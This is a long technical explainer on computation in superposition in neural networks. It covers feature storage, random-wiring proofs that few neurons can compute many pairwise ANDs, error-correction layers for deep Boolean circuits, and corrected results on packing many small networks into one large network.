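# Computation in superposition: the theory, the disputed toy models and the evidence from real networks

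## Storing features and computing with them

A layer of a neural network performs computation in superposition when it evaluates more non-linear functions than it has neurons. This idea goes beyond an older and better supported one, that a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions. Both come from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained network does from its weights and internal values. If many functions share the same neurons, researchers can't explain the network one neuron at a time and need another way to find the functions.

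*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the storage idea its present form with small trained networks, one of which also computed absolute values on shared neurons. Theorists have since proved that networks can compute far more functions than they have neurons. It is less clear whether training produces such networks. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) still describes storage as fairly well understood, but not computation.

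### Neurons and features

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the result. Here that function is the ReLU, which returns a number if it is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs. Their outputs, listed in order, form the layer's activation vector, so a layer of 50 neurons has a 50-dimensional activation space. A language model also carries a running vector between its layers, called the residual stream. Its coordinates are not neurons, because no ReLU is applied to them directly, so the residual stream can store features but not compute with them.

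A feature is a property of the input, such as "the text is in French", that the network represents by a number, or by 0 or 1 when the feature is Boolean. It is hard to say which properties should count as features. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but did not commit to it. In proofs and toy models, the researcher chooses the features, so the question does not arise.

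The usual assumption is that each feature i has a direction wᵢ in activation space, and that the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value fᵢ of its feature:

a = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

A linear readout recovers a feature by taking a weighted sum of the activations, with or without an added constant. It matters more than other ways of decoding because every neuron in the next layer starts by computing such a sum.

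All the theory below depends on features being sparse, meaning that only a few of them are non-zero on any one input. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, treat sparsity as an observed fact about large models. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, also need sparsity for their proofs, but consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

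### Three features in two dimensions

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature fits only if the directions overlap. The most even arrangement places three unit vectors 120 degrees apart: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses this case to separate what such a code can recover from what it loses. Reading each feature along its own direction gives the following values.

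| Active features, each with value 1 | Activation vector | Readouts of features 1, 2, 3 | The same after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, its own readout is correct, but the other two are −1/2 instead of 0. This error is called interference, and a ReLU removes it here because it is negative. When two features are active, the readout for each is half its correct value. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the activation vector is the same as for an empty input. The code works as long as the features are sparse enough that they rarely occur together.

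In general, a readout along a vector vᵢ returns the wanted term (vᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ plus an unwanted term (vᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ for each other active feature j. The readout vector vᵢ need not equal the feature's direction wᵢ. Garg and colleagues (2026) stress in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that, as a result, a feature's direction has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' readout vectors, but the directions themselves may be strongly correlated.

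Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. It works in high dimensions because two random directions in n dimensions have a squared overlap of only 1/n on average, so the number of directions that fit with every overlap below a fixed tolerance grows exponentially with n. The number of features active together is then the limit. If no overlap exceeds 0.01, ten active features of value 1 disturb the readout of an inactive one by at most 0.1, but a hundred could disturb it by as much as 1, the value of an active feature. Garg and colleagues show that a single linear readout that stays accurate on every input with up to k active features needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly as k². The non-linear decoders of compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, need only about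 k, but they solve an optimisation problem for each input, which a neuron cannot do in one step.

A polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated features, is weaker evidence of superposition than it may seem, because such neurons can occur without it. Shi and colleagues give a simple example in which two features lie along the two axes of a plane, one for each neuron, and are then rotated together by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but this isn't superposition, because the feature directions are still perpendicular and there are no more features than neurons.

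### Why storage does not settle computation

A layer stores features by a linear operation, so a linear readout can produce only a weighted sum of the original features, however many the layer stores and however cleanly. Many useful functions are not weighted sums. A simple example is the AND of two Boolean features, which is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Any function g that is a weighted sum plus a constant satisfies g(1,1) + g(0,0) = g(1,0) + g(0,1). For AND, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. Because the two sides differ by 1, the best linear approximation is off by at least a quarter on at least one of the four inputs, even if the network stores both features perfectly.

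One neuron is enough to close the gap:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = x₁ AND x₂

The sum inside the ReLU is −1 with neither feature present, 0 with one and 1 with both, so the neuron returns 0, 0 and 1. The obvious way to compute many such functions is to use one neuron for each. Computing the AND of every pair among m features this way takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 4,950 for 100 features. This is wasteful when features are sparse, because an input with two active features activates only one of the 4,950 neurons.

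Idle neurons could be shared among more features. For example, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) fires when any two of its three features are active, but an output of 1 doesn't identify which two. Identifying them would require combining this output with those of other neurons connected to different groups of features. Sharing also adds a second source of interference, because active features can now interfere by using the same neurons as well as by being stored in overlapping directions.

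Some of this error is unavoidable. Weighted sums of just two neurons' outputs give infinitely many non-linear functions, so counting the functions a layer computes is meaningful only if they are fixed in advance and none is a weighted sum of the others. The ReLUs of 100 separate inputs meet this condition. Fifty neurons cannot produce all 100 exactly through linear readouts, because the weighted sums of 50 functions and a constant span at most 51 dimensions. The claim that a layer computes more such functions than it has neurons therefore means that it approximates them on sparse inputs, unless a further non-linear step, such as rounding to 0 or 1, removes the error from the readout.

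### What counts as computation in superposition

Most authors compare the number of functions a network computes with its number of neurons, and don't constrain the rest of the network. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, ask whether a model can implement more non-linear functions than it has non-linearities when its inputs are sparse. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use nearly the same wording. Hänni and colleagues also compare the number of computed features with the number of neurons, both when each input feature has its own coordinate and when the inputs are already in superposition.

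Adler and Shavit use a stricter definition, which requires the inputs, neurons and outputs all to be in superposition. A network with 100 separate inputs, 50 neurons and 100 separate outputs could meet the looser definition but not theirs. They object that an earlier version of the theory, by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, avoids some of the main difficulties by giving each input and each output its own coordinate. This is a strong objection for deep networks, where a middle layer receives compressed features and has to pass compressed features on. However, the looser definition isolates the one step that the theory of storage leaves unexplained, how non-linear functions share neurons, and researchers can test that step on its own in small trained networks.

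From here on, "computation in superposition" means evaluating more non-linear functions of sparse features than the layer has neurons. This is the looser sense of the term, and the stricter sense is attributed to Adler and Shavit wherever it appears.

### When the next layer can use a feature

Neither definition specifies how accurately a layer must approximate a function to count as computing it. Hänni and colleagues distinguish three standards of accuracy, and which one a layer meets determines whether the next layer can use the result.

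The standard they adopt is linear representation with error ε. A layer represents the features f₁, …, fₘ in this sense if there are readout vectors r₁, …, rₘ such that, for every feature k and every allowed input x,

|rₖ·a(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε

where the readout may include a constant. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) takes over the same definition. Its strength lies in the word "every": the bound covers rare inputs as well as common ones. Suppose two features meet it, and let a neuron in the next layer compute ReLU(r₁·a + r₂·a − 1). The two readouts together are off by less than 2ε. A ReLU never enlarges a difference between two numbers, so the neuron's output lies within 2ε of the true AND. With ε = 0.05 the result is still within 0.1, good enough to serve as an input in its turn. Since this bound doubles at each step, long chains of computation need some way of reducing the error as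 they go.

A weaker standard requires only that a hyperplane separate the inputs that have the feature from those that lack it, so that some linear readout is always higher when the feature is present. Researchers usually apply this test when they train a linear classifier, or probe, on activations. It is too weak a test of computation. If each Boolean input has its own coordinate, the sum x₁ + x₂ is 2 when both features are present and at most 1 otherwise, so a hyperplane already separates the inputs where their AND is true from the rest. The same holds for every other pair, so by this standard a layer that does nothing would have computed all the pairwise ANDs. The first standard excludes this case when ε is below a quarter, as the earlier calculation shows.

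Features can also be separable even when their readouts vary widely in size. If the readout for each of two features is at most 0.49 when the feature is absent and anywhere from 0.51 to 5 when it is present, the AND neuron may return 0.02 when both are present and 4 when only one is, the reverse of what it should do. Two extra neurons for each feature could turn its readout into a clean 0 or 1, but using separate neurons for each feature gives up the savings in neurons that sharing was meant to provide.

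Hänni and colleagues go further and claim that two features can be separable even though no ReLU layer makes their AND separable, a claim that Shi and colleagues repeat. The example given is a square of points (x₁, x₂), with one feature present when x₁ is positive and the other when x₂ is. This example does not work as stated, because three neurons are enough to compute the smaller coordinate as ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is positive exactly when both features are present. The accompanying argument does rule out an output close to 1 for every point with both features and close to 0 for every other point. Points on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close together, and a layer with finite weights cannot keep their outputs a fixed distance apart.

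Under the remaining standard, which Hänni and colleagues find in the work of Elhage and colleagues, each readout passes through a ReLU and the error must be small on average over the inputs. An example from Shi and colleagues shows that a code can meet this standard and still lose the information needed to compute an AND. The code stores two Boolean features in a single dimension as a = f₁ − f₂ and reads them as ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a). Both readings are correct unless both features are active. If each feature is active independently on one input in a hundred, both are active on one input in ten thousand, so the average squared error per feature is only 0.0001. But a = 0 both when the two features are active and when neither is, so no later layer, however wide, can distinguish these cases. It therefore can't compute the AND, which equals 1 only when both features are active.

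## A proof that few neurons can compute many ANDs

A single layer can compute the AND of every pair of m Boolean inputs using far fewer neurons than there are pairs and, when m is large, fewer neurons than inputs. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni described how in a forum post, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, which they presented as lightly edited private notes. By July 2024, they and Lawrence Chan had expanded its first part into the paper by Hänni and colleagues that contains the theorems below.

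In the task, called universal AND, a layer of d neurons receives a list of m zeros and ones with at most s ones. For every pair of entries, there must be a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs that is within ε of the pair's AND on every allowed list. The task bears on other Boolean functions too, because every Boolean function is a weighted sum of ANDs of different sizes. For two entries, x₁ OR x₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ AND x₂), and XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1, equals x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂).

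### Random wiring

The construction connects each neuron to each input with probability p, independently of all the other connections. A connection has weight 1 and every neuron has a bias of −1, so a neuron's output is

ReLU(number of active inputs it connects to − 1)

This is 0 when at most one of its inputs is active, 1 when two are, and 2 when three are.

The readout for a pair of inputs is the average output of their shared neurons, meaning the neurons connected to both. If both inputs are active, all the shared neurons fire. If only one is active, a shared neuron fires only when it also connects to some other active input. Because the wiring is random, any one outside input connects to few of the shared neurons, so it has little effect on the average.

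Let c be the number of active inputs outside the pair to which a shared neuron connects. The neuron outputs 1 + c if both members of the pair are active and c if one is. If neither is active, it outputs c − 1, or 0 when c is 0. The readout is therefore at least the true AND and exceeds it by at most the average of c over the shared neurons, so the error is small if that average is small.

### An example with 10,000 inputs

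For example, a layer of 10,000 neurons might receive 10,000 inputs, which form 49,995,000 pairs. With p = 0.05, each neuron connects to about 500 inputs. On average, a given pair of inputs shares 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 neurons, three given inputs share 1.25, and four share 0.0625. These numbers give the average readout for a pair in each case.

| Active inputs | Shared neurons that fire | Average readout | True AND |
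|---|---|---|---|
| Both members of the pair | all 25, with output 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both members and one outside input | all 25, of which about 1.25 output 2 | 1.05 | 1 |
| One member | none | 0 | 0 |
| One member and one outside input | about 1.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Two outside inputs | about 0.06 | 0.0025 | 0 |

One neuron per AND would take almost 50 million neurons, 5,000 times as many. Using fewer neurons introduces a small error, most often when one of an AND's two inputs is active together with an unrelated input.

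The entries are averages over random wirings, but the accuracy standard applies to every pair and every input. If a pair shares exactly 25 neurons, one or two of the 9,998 other inputs will typically connect to seven or more of them. When such an input is active together with one member of the pair, the readout is at least 0.28 instead of 0. A weighted sum of the raw inputs has a smaller error, since it can approximate an AND to within 0.25 without any neurons.

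A few pairs have much larger errors. Among almost 50 million pairs, about two should share three neurons or fewer. If a pair shares only three, some 1,400 other inputs connect to at least one of those neurons, and each can shift the readout by a third or more. These errors do not average out over time. Once the weights are fixed, the same combination of inputs always produces the same error, so a later layer that depends on that AND receives a wrong value whenever the combination recurs. An average error of 0.05 is therefore weak evidence that the next layer can rely on all the ANDs.

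### Why the width grows so slowly

Adding neurons solves this problem. If p stays at 0.05, an outside input still connects to a twentieth of a pair's shared neurons on average, but the fraction varies less around that average when pairs share more neurons.

With 60,000 neurons, each pair of inputs shares 150 on average, and the probability that a given outside input connects to a quarter or more of a given pair's shared neurons is below one in ten trillion. There are about 500 billion combinations of a pair and an outside input, so the expected number that reach a quarter is about 0.04, and at least 96% of random wirings have none. If at most two inputs are active at once, ruling out these combinations covers every case in the table, so 60,000 neurons can compute all 49,995,000 ANDs with every error below a quarter. A similar calculation shows that 600,000 neurons with p = 0.04 bring every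 error below 0.1, with about 80 times fewer neurons than pairs.

A tenfold increase in m multiplies the number of combinations by a thousand. But the probability of a bad combination falls exponentially with the number of shared neurons, so about 35 more shared neurons per pair offset the increase. This takes about 14,000 more neurons in the layer. For errors below a quarter, 100,000 inputs need about 74,000 neurons and a million inputs need about 88,000. Each tenfold increase in m adds the same number of neurons, so the width grows as the logarithm of m.

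The same argument works for any fixed limit s on the number of active inputs. The number of allowed inputs grows roughly as mˢ, whose logarithm is s log m, so the number of shared neurons again needs to grow only with log m. If the expected number of failures for a random wiring, counted over all pairs and all allowed inputs, is below one, then at least one wiring has no failures.

Hänni and colleagues use a looser version of this argument. They set p = log² m/√d, so that a pair shares about log⁴ m neurons and a triple about log⁶ m/√d. For fixed s, their error bound has order log² m/√d when at least one member of the pair is active and log⁴ m/d when neither is. They round the total up to log⁴ m/√d and conclude that a width of order log⁸ m/ε² is enough. This width is polylogarithmic in m, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of log m. Holding p at a small constant, as in the example,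 needs only a width proportional to log m, but the width then grows as 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε².

The eighth power of the logarithm is large at realistic sizes. For 10,000 inputs, the natural logarithm is about 9.2 and its eighth power is about 52 million, which is more than the number of pairs even before the division by ε². If the constant in front is 1 and ε is 0.1, the formula starts to give fewer neurons than pairs somewhere between 100,000 and a million inputs. At 10,000 inputs the theorem doesn't guarantee that fewer neurons than pairs are enough, and showing that they are requires a direct count like the one above.

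Changing the bias to −2 is enough to compute ANDs of three inputs. A neuron then fires only when at least three of its inputs are active, and the readout averages the neurons that connect to all three members of the triple. Fewer neurons connect to three given inputs than to two. With p = 0.05, only one neuron in 8,000 does, so a layer needs 200,000 neurons for a triple to share 25. Hänni and colleagues instead raise p to log² m/d^(1/n) for ANDs of n inputs, which saves neurons but makes the errors shrink more slowly as the layer grows. With these ANDs, a single layer can represent any Boolean function of a few features, but the number of neurons needed grows quickly with the number of features.

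### When the inputs are already in superposition

So far each input has had its own coordinate. In the middle of a deep network, the m features would share d coordinates, and no neuron could connect to one feature alone. Hänni and colleagues replace each connection with a linear readout, so a neuron adds up the readouts of all the features in its random subset and subtracts 1.

If the features are stored in superposition along random directions, each active feature disturbs the readout of every other feature by about 1/√d, with a random sign. A neuron adds up about mp readouts, most of them for absent features, so each active feature adds an error of about √(mp/d) to the sum. With 10,000 dimensions, 10,000 neurons, p = 0.05 and 200,000 features, each neuron adds up 10,000 readouts that are each off by about 0.01 when a single feature is active. The sum is then off by about 1, which is as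 large as the bias, and about one in six of the neurons that should stay at zero will fire. Smaller errors also matter, because a neuron with exactly one active feature in its subset has an input of zero to its ReLU, so any positive error passes through to the output.

The sum stays accurate only while m is well below d/p. If p falls much below 1/√d, some pairs share no neurons, so m can grow to about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. This means m features need about m^(2/3) neurons, the figure in the paper's abstract. The general theorem in the appendix covers a chosen list of about m pairs, and its condition gives the same exponent when s is fixed and the input interference is about 1/√d. So does the condition for error-correction layers, which reduce accumulated interference between steps of a deep circuit.

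Theorem 2 in the paper gives a smaller width, about √m/ε², but the proof does not support it. The appendix derives this width by applying the general theorem to all the pairs among a smaller set of inputs. A set of n inputs has about n²/2 pairs, for which the theorem requires a width of about n^(4/3). This is more than the number of inputs and far more than √n. The smaller width also conflicts with the estimate of accumulated error, because at a width of √m the error in each neuron's sum grows as d^(1/4) instead of shrinking. The argument establishes only a width of m^(2/3) for the random wiring, though smaller widths are possible with different weights.

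### An untrained layer already represents every AND

The wiring so far was designed for the task, with weights of exactly 0 or 1. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a layer with random weights and no bias represents every pairwise AND. They draw each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, much as programmers initialise a network before training.

The readout for a pair is the sum of the neurons' outputs, each with a plus or minus sign, divided by a constant. An output gets a plus if the neuron's weights on the two members of the pair have the same sign, and a minus otherwise.

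Suppose first that only the two members are active and that the weights have a standard deviation of 1. In half of the neurons, the plus group, the two weights have the same sign. Neurons with two positive weights output their sum, about 1.6 on average, and neurons with two negative weights output 0, so the group's average is 0.8. In the other half, the minus group, the two weights partly cancel, and the average output is only about 0.33. The plus group's total output therefore exceeds the minus group's by about 0.23d, and dividing the difference by this amount makes the readout 1.

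If only one member of the pair is active, the inactive member's weights don't affect any output, but their signs still help determine which outputs are added and which are subtracted. Those signs are independent of everything that does affect the outputs, so the positive and negative terms cancel on average. The same happens when neither member is active. The remaining sum of d terms with random signs grows only as √d, so after the division it leaves an error of order 1/√d.

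With 10,000 inputs, of which at most two are active, about 25,000 random neurons bring every error below a quarter for all 49,995,000 pairs at once. This figure comes from the same kind of count as before and is lower than the 60,000 neurons in the wired example. Single inputs can be read from the same outputs by multiplying each neuron's output by the sign of its weight on that input, then summing and rescaling. An untrained layer therefore also represents every pairwise XOR and OR, since these are weighted sums of single inputs and ANDs. A probe that finds such a function in a trained network may only be detecting a by-product of random weights.

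The scale of the sign-matching readout depends on how many inputs are active, a weakness that the short statement of the theorem omits. Other active inputs add to a neuron's sum and shrink the difference between the plus and minus groups roughly as 1/√s, where s is the number of active features. If the readout is scaled to give 1 for an active pair when ten features are active, it gives about 2.8 when the pair is active alone. The detailed version in the appendix deals with this by requiring all activation vectors to have nearly the same length, which holds when exactly s features are active and their directions are nearly perpendicular.

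Under that condition, random weights also handle inputs in superposition, far better than the wired construction does. Corollary 4 in the paper allows m to be any fixed power of d, such as d³, with an error of about 1/√d up to logarithmic factors. The wired construction does worse because each neuron adds up thousands of readouts for absent features and picks up an error from each. A random weight matrix acts on the activation vector as a whole instead of reading individual features. That vector contains only the directions of the active features, so absent features contribute nothing, however many there are. The remaining interference comes from overlaps between the few active directions and the pair in question, and these stay close to 1/√d as long as m is at most polynomial in d.

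If the number of active features varies, Hänni and colleagues need three layers instead of one. The two extra layers estimate the length of the activation vector, then add a multiple of a fixed random vector nearly perpendicular to all the feature directions. This brings every input to about the same length with little effect on the features' readouts. The paper thus makes three separate claims about width. The random wiring reaches a width of m^(2/3). The √m width in Theorem 2 has no valid derivation from the general theorem. The width for a polynomial number of features requires random weights and inputs of nearly constant length.

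### What the proofs assume

All these results concern Boolean features. The bias of −1 separates one active input from two only because an active input has the value 1. If two features each have the value 0.4, their sum is 0.8 and the neuron outputs 0, so the layer cannot distinguish this input from one with no active features. Hänni and colleagues consider it plausible that features with more than two values, or with continuous values, are common in real networks, but they leave these to future work.

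Sparsity has to hold on every input, and relaxing it requires many more neurons. In the example with p = 0.05, one active member of a pair together with 20 unrelated active inputs gives an average readout of 1, the value that should mean both members are active. Halving p would halve the error, but it would also cut the number of shared neurons to a quarter, so the layer would need four times as many neurons to restore that number. The width therefore has to grow at least as the square of s, and faster once the larger number of possible inputs is taken into account.

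The neuron count also leaves out the readouts, which have far more weights than the layer. The example has about 5 million connections from inputs to neurons, while its 49,995,000 readouts have about 25 non-zero weights each, or 1.25 billion in total. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* explicitly does not claim that any practical network contains an output layer this large. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies a toy model of the universal AND problem, justifies the omission by treating the neurons as the bottleneck and the readout as a stand-in for a probe or for later layers that use many of the ANDs. This is reasonable for a claim about non-linear functions, because a readout is linear. But "computing 50 million ANDs" then describes what a later layer could read. A next layer of 10,000 neurons can take only 10,000 weighted sums, so it will use only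 a selection of them.

Selecting particular ANDs and passing them on in compressed form is harder than making all of them readable. For a chosen list of m′ ANDs, on inputs with at most two active variables, Adler and Shavit construct a network of constant depth with about √m′ log m′ neurons per layer, and lower bounds rule out much smaller networks. Fifty million ANDs would take thousands of neurons, even ignoring the constants and the logarithm. These limits do not apply to universal AND because it is always the same function, so the layer's weights do not need to record which pairs matter and can be random.

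One can also describe the wired layer without mentioning superposition. Each neuron counts how many of its 500 inputs are active beyond the first, so 10,000 neurons compute 10,000 functions. This description is exact, while the description in terms of ANDs is approximate. The exact description would also be more useful if a later layer just added up the neurons' outputs. The pairwise ANDs become the natural units when later layers average over shared neurons, as the readouts do, because the random subset of inputs behind any single neuron then has no meaning of its own. The proofs show that such readouts exist, but whether a trained network uses them depends on the weights its later layers learn.

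## Deep circuits and many small networks inside one large network

A layer that computes in superposition produces results with small errors, and the next layer takes in those errors and adds its own. If every layer enlarges the errors it receives, a deep network fails even if each layer is accurate on its own. Theorists have worked out how to limit the errors for Boolean circuits and for collections of small neural networks, though they underestimated the errors in their first attempt for small networks.

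### How errors grow with depth

Suppose both inputs to the AND neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) should be 1 but are 0.99. The output is 0.98, so the error has doubled. If each later layer takes the AND of two such outputs, the value falls from 0.99 through 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.84, 0.68 and 0.36 to 0 after seven layers, when it should still be 1.

Errors around 0 behave differently. If both inputs should be 0 but are 0.01, the sum inside the ReLU is −0.98 and the output is exactly 0. A ReLU is flat below zero, so it removes small errors there, but above zero it passes them on in full. Removing errors around 1 as well takes a function that is flat around both values, and two ReLUs are enough to build one:

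step(x) = ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5)

This function is 0 for every x up to 0.25 and 1 for every x from 0.75 upwards. A network that applies it after every AND removes errors smaller than 0.25 before the next layer can double them. But using separate neurons to correct each feature would lose the benefit of sharing, so the correction has to share neurons too.

### A correction layer with shared neurons

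Hänni and colleagues design a layer that corrects m features with d rounding units, where m can grow almost as fast as d^1.5. Each unit consists of eight ReLU neurons that together round a number to the nearest integer between −2 and 2, provided the number lies within a third of that integer. Each feature has a codeword, here a random set of about √d units, each with a random plus or minus sign. Each unit adds up the signed readouts of all the features whose codewords contain it and rounds the total.

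For example, suppose one feature is active with a readout of 0.95 instead of 1, while the readouts of the absent features are close to 0 but not exactly 0. Each unit in the active feature's codeword receives 0.95 or −0.95 plus a sum of small errors, and rounds the total to 1 or −1. Every other unit receives only small errors and rounds their sum to 0. The result is exactly the active feature's codeword.

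The next layer reads a feature by multiplying each unit in its codeword by its sign and taking the average. Codewords overlap, so this readout has a new error, but that error is about 1/√d however noisy the input was, so errors no longer build up from layer to layer. In Lemma 7 of the paper, the result is a reduction in interference by a power of log m, enough to offset the interference an AND layer adds.

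The correction fails if the small errors in a unit add up to more than a third. It can also fail if three or more active features share a unit, since their total may lie outside the range from −2 to 2. Such overlaps are rare when few features are active, so the small errors limit m.

The exponent 1.5 depends on the length of the codewords. If each codeword contains k units, each unit belongs to about mk/d codewords. When every readout is off by ε with a random sign, a unit's total is off by about ε√(mk/d), so shorter codewords make this error smaller. But when two features share one unit, activating one changes the other's readout by 1/k, so short codewords leave larger errors for the next layer. Lengthening the codewords reduces these overlap errors only up to about k = √d, beyond which two codewords share several units and the error stays near 1/√d. With k = √d and ε = 1/√d, a unit's total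 error is about √(m/d^1.5), which is small while m is well below d^1.5.

At realistic widths the capacity is much smaller than this exponent suggests. With 10,000 units, each codeword has 100 units, and one active feature disturbs every other feature's readout by about 0.01. With 20,000 features, each unit adds up 200 readouts and its total is off by about 0.14, so about 98% of the units round correctly. With a million features, which is d^1.5, each unit adds up 10,000 readouts and the error is about 1, three times what rounding can remove. The 10,000 units also contain 80,000 ReLU neurons, twice the 40,000 that separate steps for 20,000 features would need, so the shared correction saves neurons only in much wider layers.

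### Boolean circuits of any polynomial depth

A Boolean circuit of width m has layers of m gates, each with at most two inputs from the previous layer. Any such gate is a weighted sum of its inputs, their AND and a constant, so a network can emulate one layer of the circuit with one AND layer. The construction in Theorem 8 of the paper by Hänni and colleagues alternates AND layers with correction layers. A network of depth 2L can then emulate a circuit of depth L, using a width of about m^(2/3)·s² up to logarithmic factors, where s is the largest number of gates active in any layer. For fixed s, a network of width d can emulate circuits of width about d^1.5.

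A single layer could also emulate the whole circuit, but a gate at depth L can depend on 2^L inputs, so the layer's width would grow exponentially with depth. With correction layers, the width doesn't grow with depth, as long as the depth is at most a fixed power of m. This condition comes from the random codewords, which have a small chance of failing at each layer. That chance shrinks faster than any power of m, so the total chance of failure over that many layers is still small.

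The proof sketch for Theorem 8 takes its AND layers from Theorem 2, whose √m width has no valid derivation. This does not undermine Theorem 8, because a layer of the circuit needs only about m chosen ANDs rather than the AND of every pair, and the general theorem covers these at width m^(2/3).

A stronger restriction is that every layer of the circuit must be sparse, not just the input. A layer with many NOT gates breaks this condition, because a NOT gate outputs 1 whenever its input is absent, and sparse features are nearly always absent. A gate for "x and not y" avoids this problem because it outputs 0 whenever x is absent. The theorem also allows failures on a negligible fraction of the inputs that meet the condition.

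### Packing small networks into a large one

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, replace the Boolean gates with whole neural networks. They combine T small networks that perform unrelated tasks into one large network that can perform all the tasks, provided only a few of the small networks receive a non-zero input at a time. The features can now take any numerical value, but each small network must tolerate a little noise.

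The small networks are w neurons wide and the large one is d neurons wide, and each network's residual stream has the same width as the network. The embedding assigns each small network a random w-dimensional subspace of the large residual stream. It also represents each small neuron by about log d randomly chosen neurons of the large network. At each layer, the large network reads the small network's activations from the subspace, applies the small network's input weights and sends each result to all the copies of the corresponding neuron. It then averages over the copies, applies the output weights and writes the result back to the subspace.

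Some interference arises because two active small networks may share a large neuron, which then receives conflicting inputs. Averaging over the copies removes most of this error, provided the active networks share only a small fraction of them. More interference arises because the subspaces are not perpendicular, so an active network disturbs each other network's readings by about √(w/d) of its own size. A large neuron serves about Tw·log d/d small networks and picks up this disturbance through the weights of each of them. With s active networks, the total noise on a neuron is about

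(w/d)·√(sT log d)

This noise is tolerable while T is below about d²/(s·w²), ignoring the logarithm. A large layer has about d² weights and a small one about w², so capacity depends on the number of parameters instead of the number of neurons. For example, a network 10,000 neurons wide has room for 1,000 networks of width 10 if each gets its own neurons. Dividing the number of weights in a large layer by the number in a small one gives room for a million, before dividing by s and the logarithm. Bushnaq and Mendel doubt that any construction could do fundamentally better, because the parameters must contain enough information to specify every task.

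### The mistake about depth

This calculation gives the noise in one layer. A commenter on the post pointed out that the noise compounds too much from layer to layer, and in August 2025 the authors acknowledged in a note that some of the mathematics was wrong. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) presents a corrected version.

The problem comes from the inactive small networks. Their activations should be zero, but their weights remain in the large network. When a signal spills over from an active network into an inactive one, it passes through those weights, and some of the result reaches the active networks in the next layer. Each spill is small, but almost all of the T small networks are inactive and can contribute. Unless something blocks this path, each layer multiplies the error by about √(Tw/d), where Tw is the total number of neurons per layer in the small networks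 and d is the number in the large one. The error therefore grows exponentially with depth when Tw is greater than d, which is also the condition for sharing to save neurons.

Linsefors and Bushnaq use the flat part of the ReLU to block noise. They require the neurons of an inactive small network to stay at exactly zero even when a little noise reaches them. A neuron in the large network that serves only inactive small networks then receives a negative total input and outputs 0, so noise can pass only through neurons that serve at least one active network.

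To make this work, they drop the residual stream and choose the shared neurons more carefully. Each small neuron has a codeword of k large neurons, and the codewords of any two small networks share at most one large neuron for each small neuron. The embedding weights are never negative, because a sign change would activate a ReLU that should stay inactive. The codewords are also reshuffled at every layer, because small networks that repeatedly shared neurons would produce much larger errors.

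With these changes, the noise in inactive networks stops growing. In active networks, the noise at layer l is about √((l − 1)·sT)·w/d from the second layer onwards, so it grows only as the square root of depth. The table compares the two cases for 5,000 small networks of width 10 in a large network of width 10,000, with two active at a time. It sets the size of a correct activation and all constant factors to 1.

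| Layer | Error if nothing blocks the noise | Error in active networks with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 62 | 0.3 |

The average error stays small while T is well below d²/(s·w²), as in the original post. If the error must stay small for every small network on every input, the limit falls to d²/(s²·w²), up to logarithmic factors. The extra factor of s appears because there are about Tˢ ways to choose the active networks, and the largest of that many random errors is about √(s log T) times the typical one.

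The correction therefore preserved the link between capacity and parameter count, but not the original embedding or its account of depth. The new limit is an unproven estimate that treats the errors as largely independent and normally distributed and ignores constant factors.

For fixed s and w, this estimate grows as d², faster than the d^1.5 in Theorem 8. The difference again comes from codeword length. Hänni and colleagues use about √d units per feature so that even the worst overlap causes an error of only about 1/√d. Linsefors and Bushnaq use much shorter codewords, so fewer small networks share each neuron and it picks up less noise. However, an inactive network that shares neurons with all the active ones can have an error of up to about s/k. Adler and Shavit's construction for a chosen list of ANDs also comes close to d², so the exponent 1.5 comes from one method of proof, not from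 a limit on what networks can do.

The corrected analysis also implies that training a toy model with one layer of neurons cannot show whether networks learn to suppress the largest error. This noise first appears in the second layer, because the inputs to the first can be arranged to suit that layer, so a one-layer model has no need to suppress it. Linsefors expects deeper networks to connect each small network to only a small fraction of their neurons, since any connection that lets a signal through also lets noise through. In her preliminary experiments, one-layer networks did not learn such sparse connections until she added noise to their inputs. She considers this weak evidence, partly because she trained with a squared-error loss that does little to keep the small networks separate.

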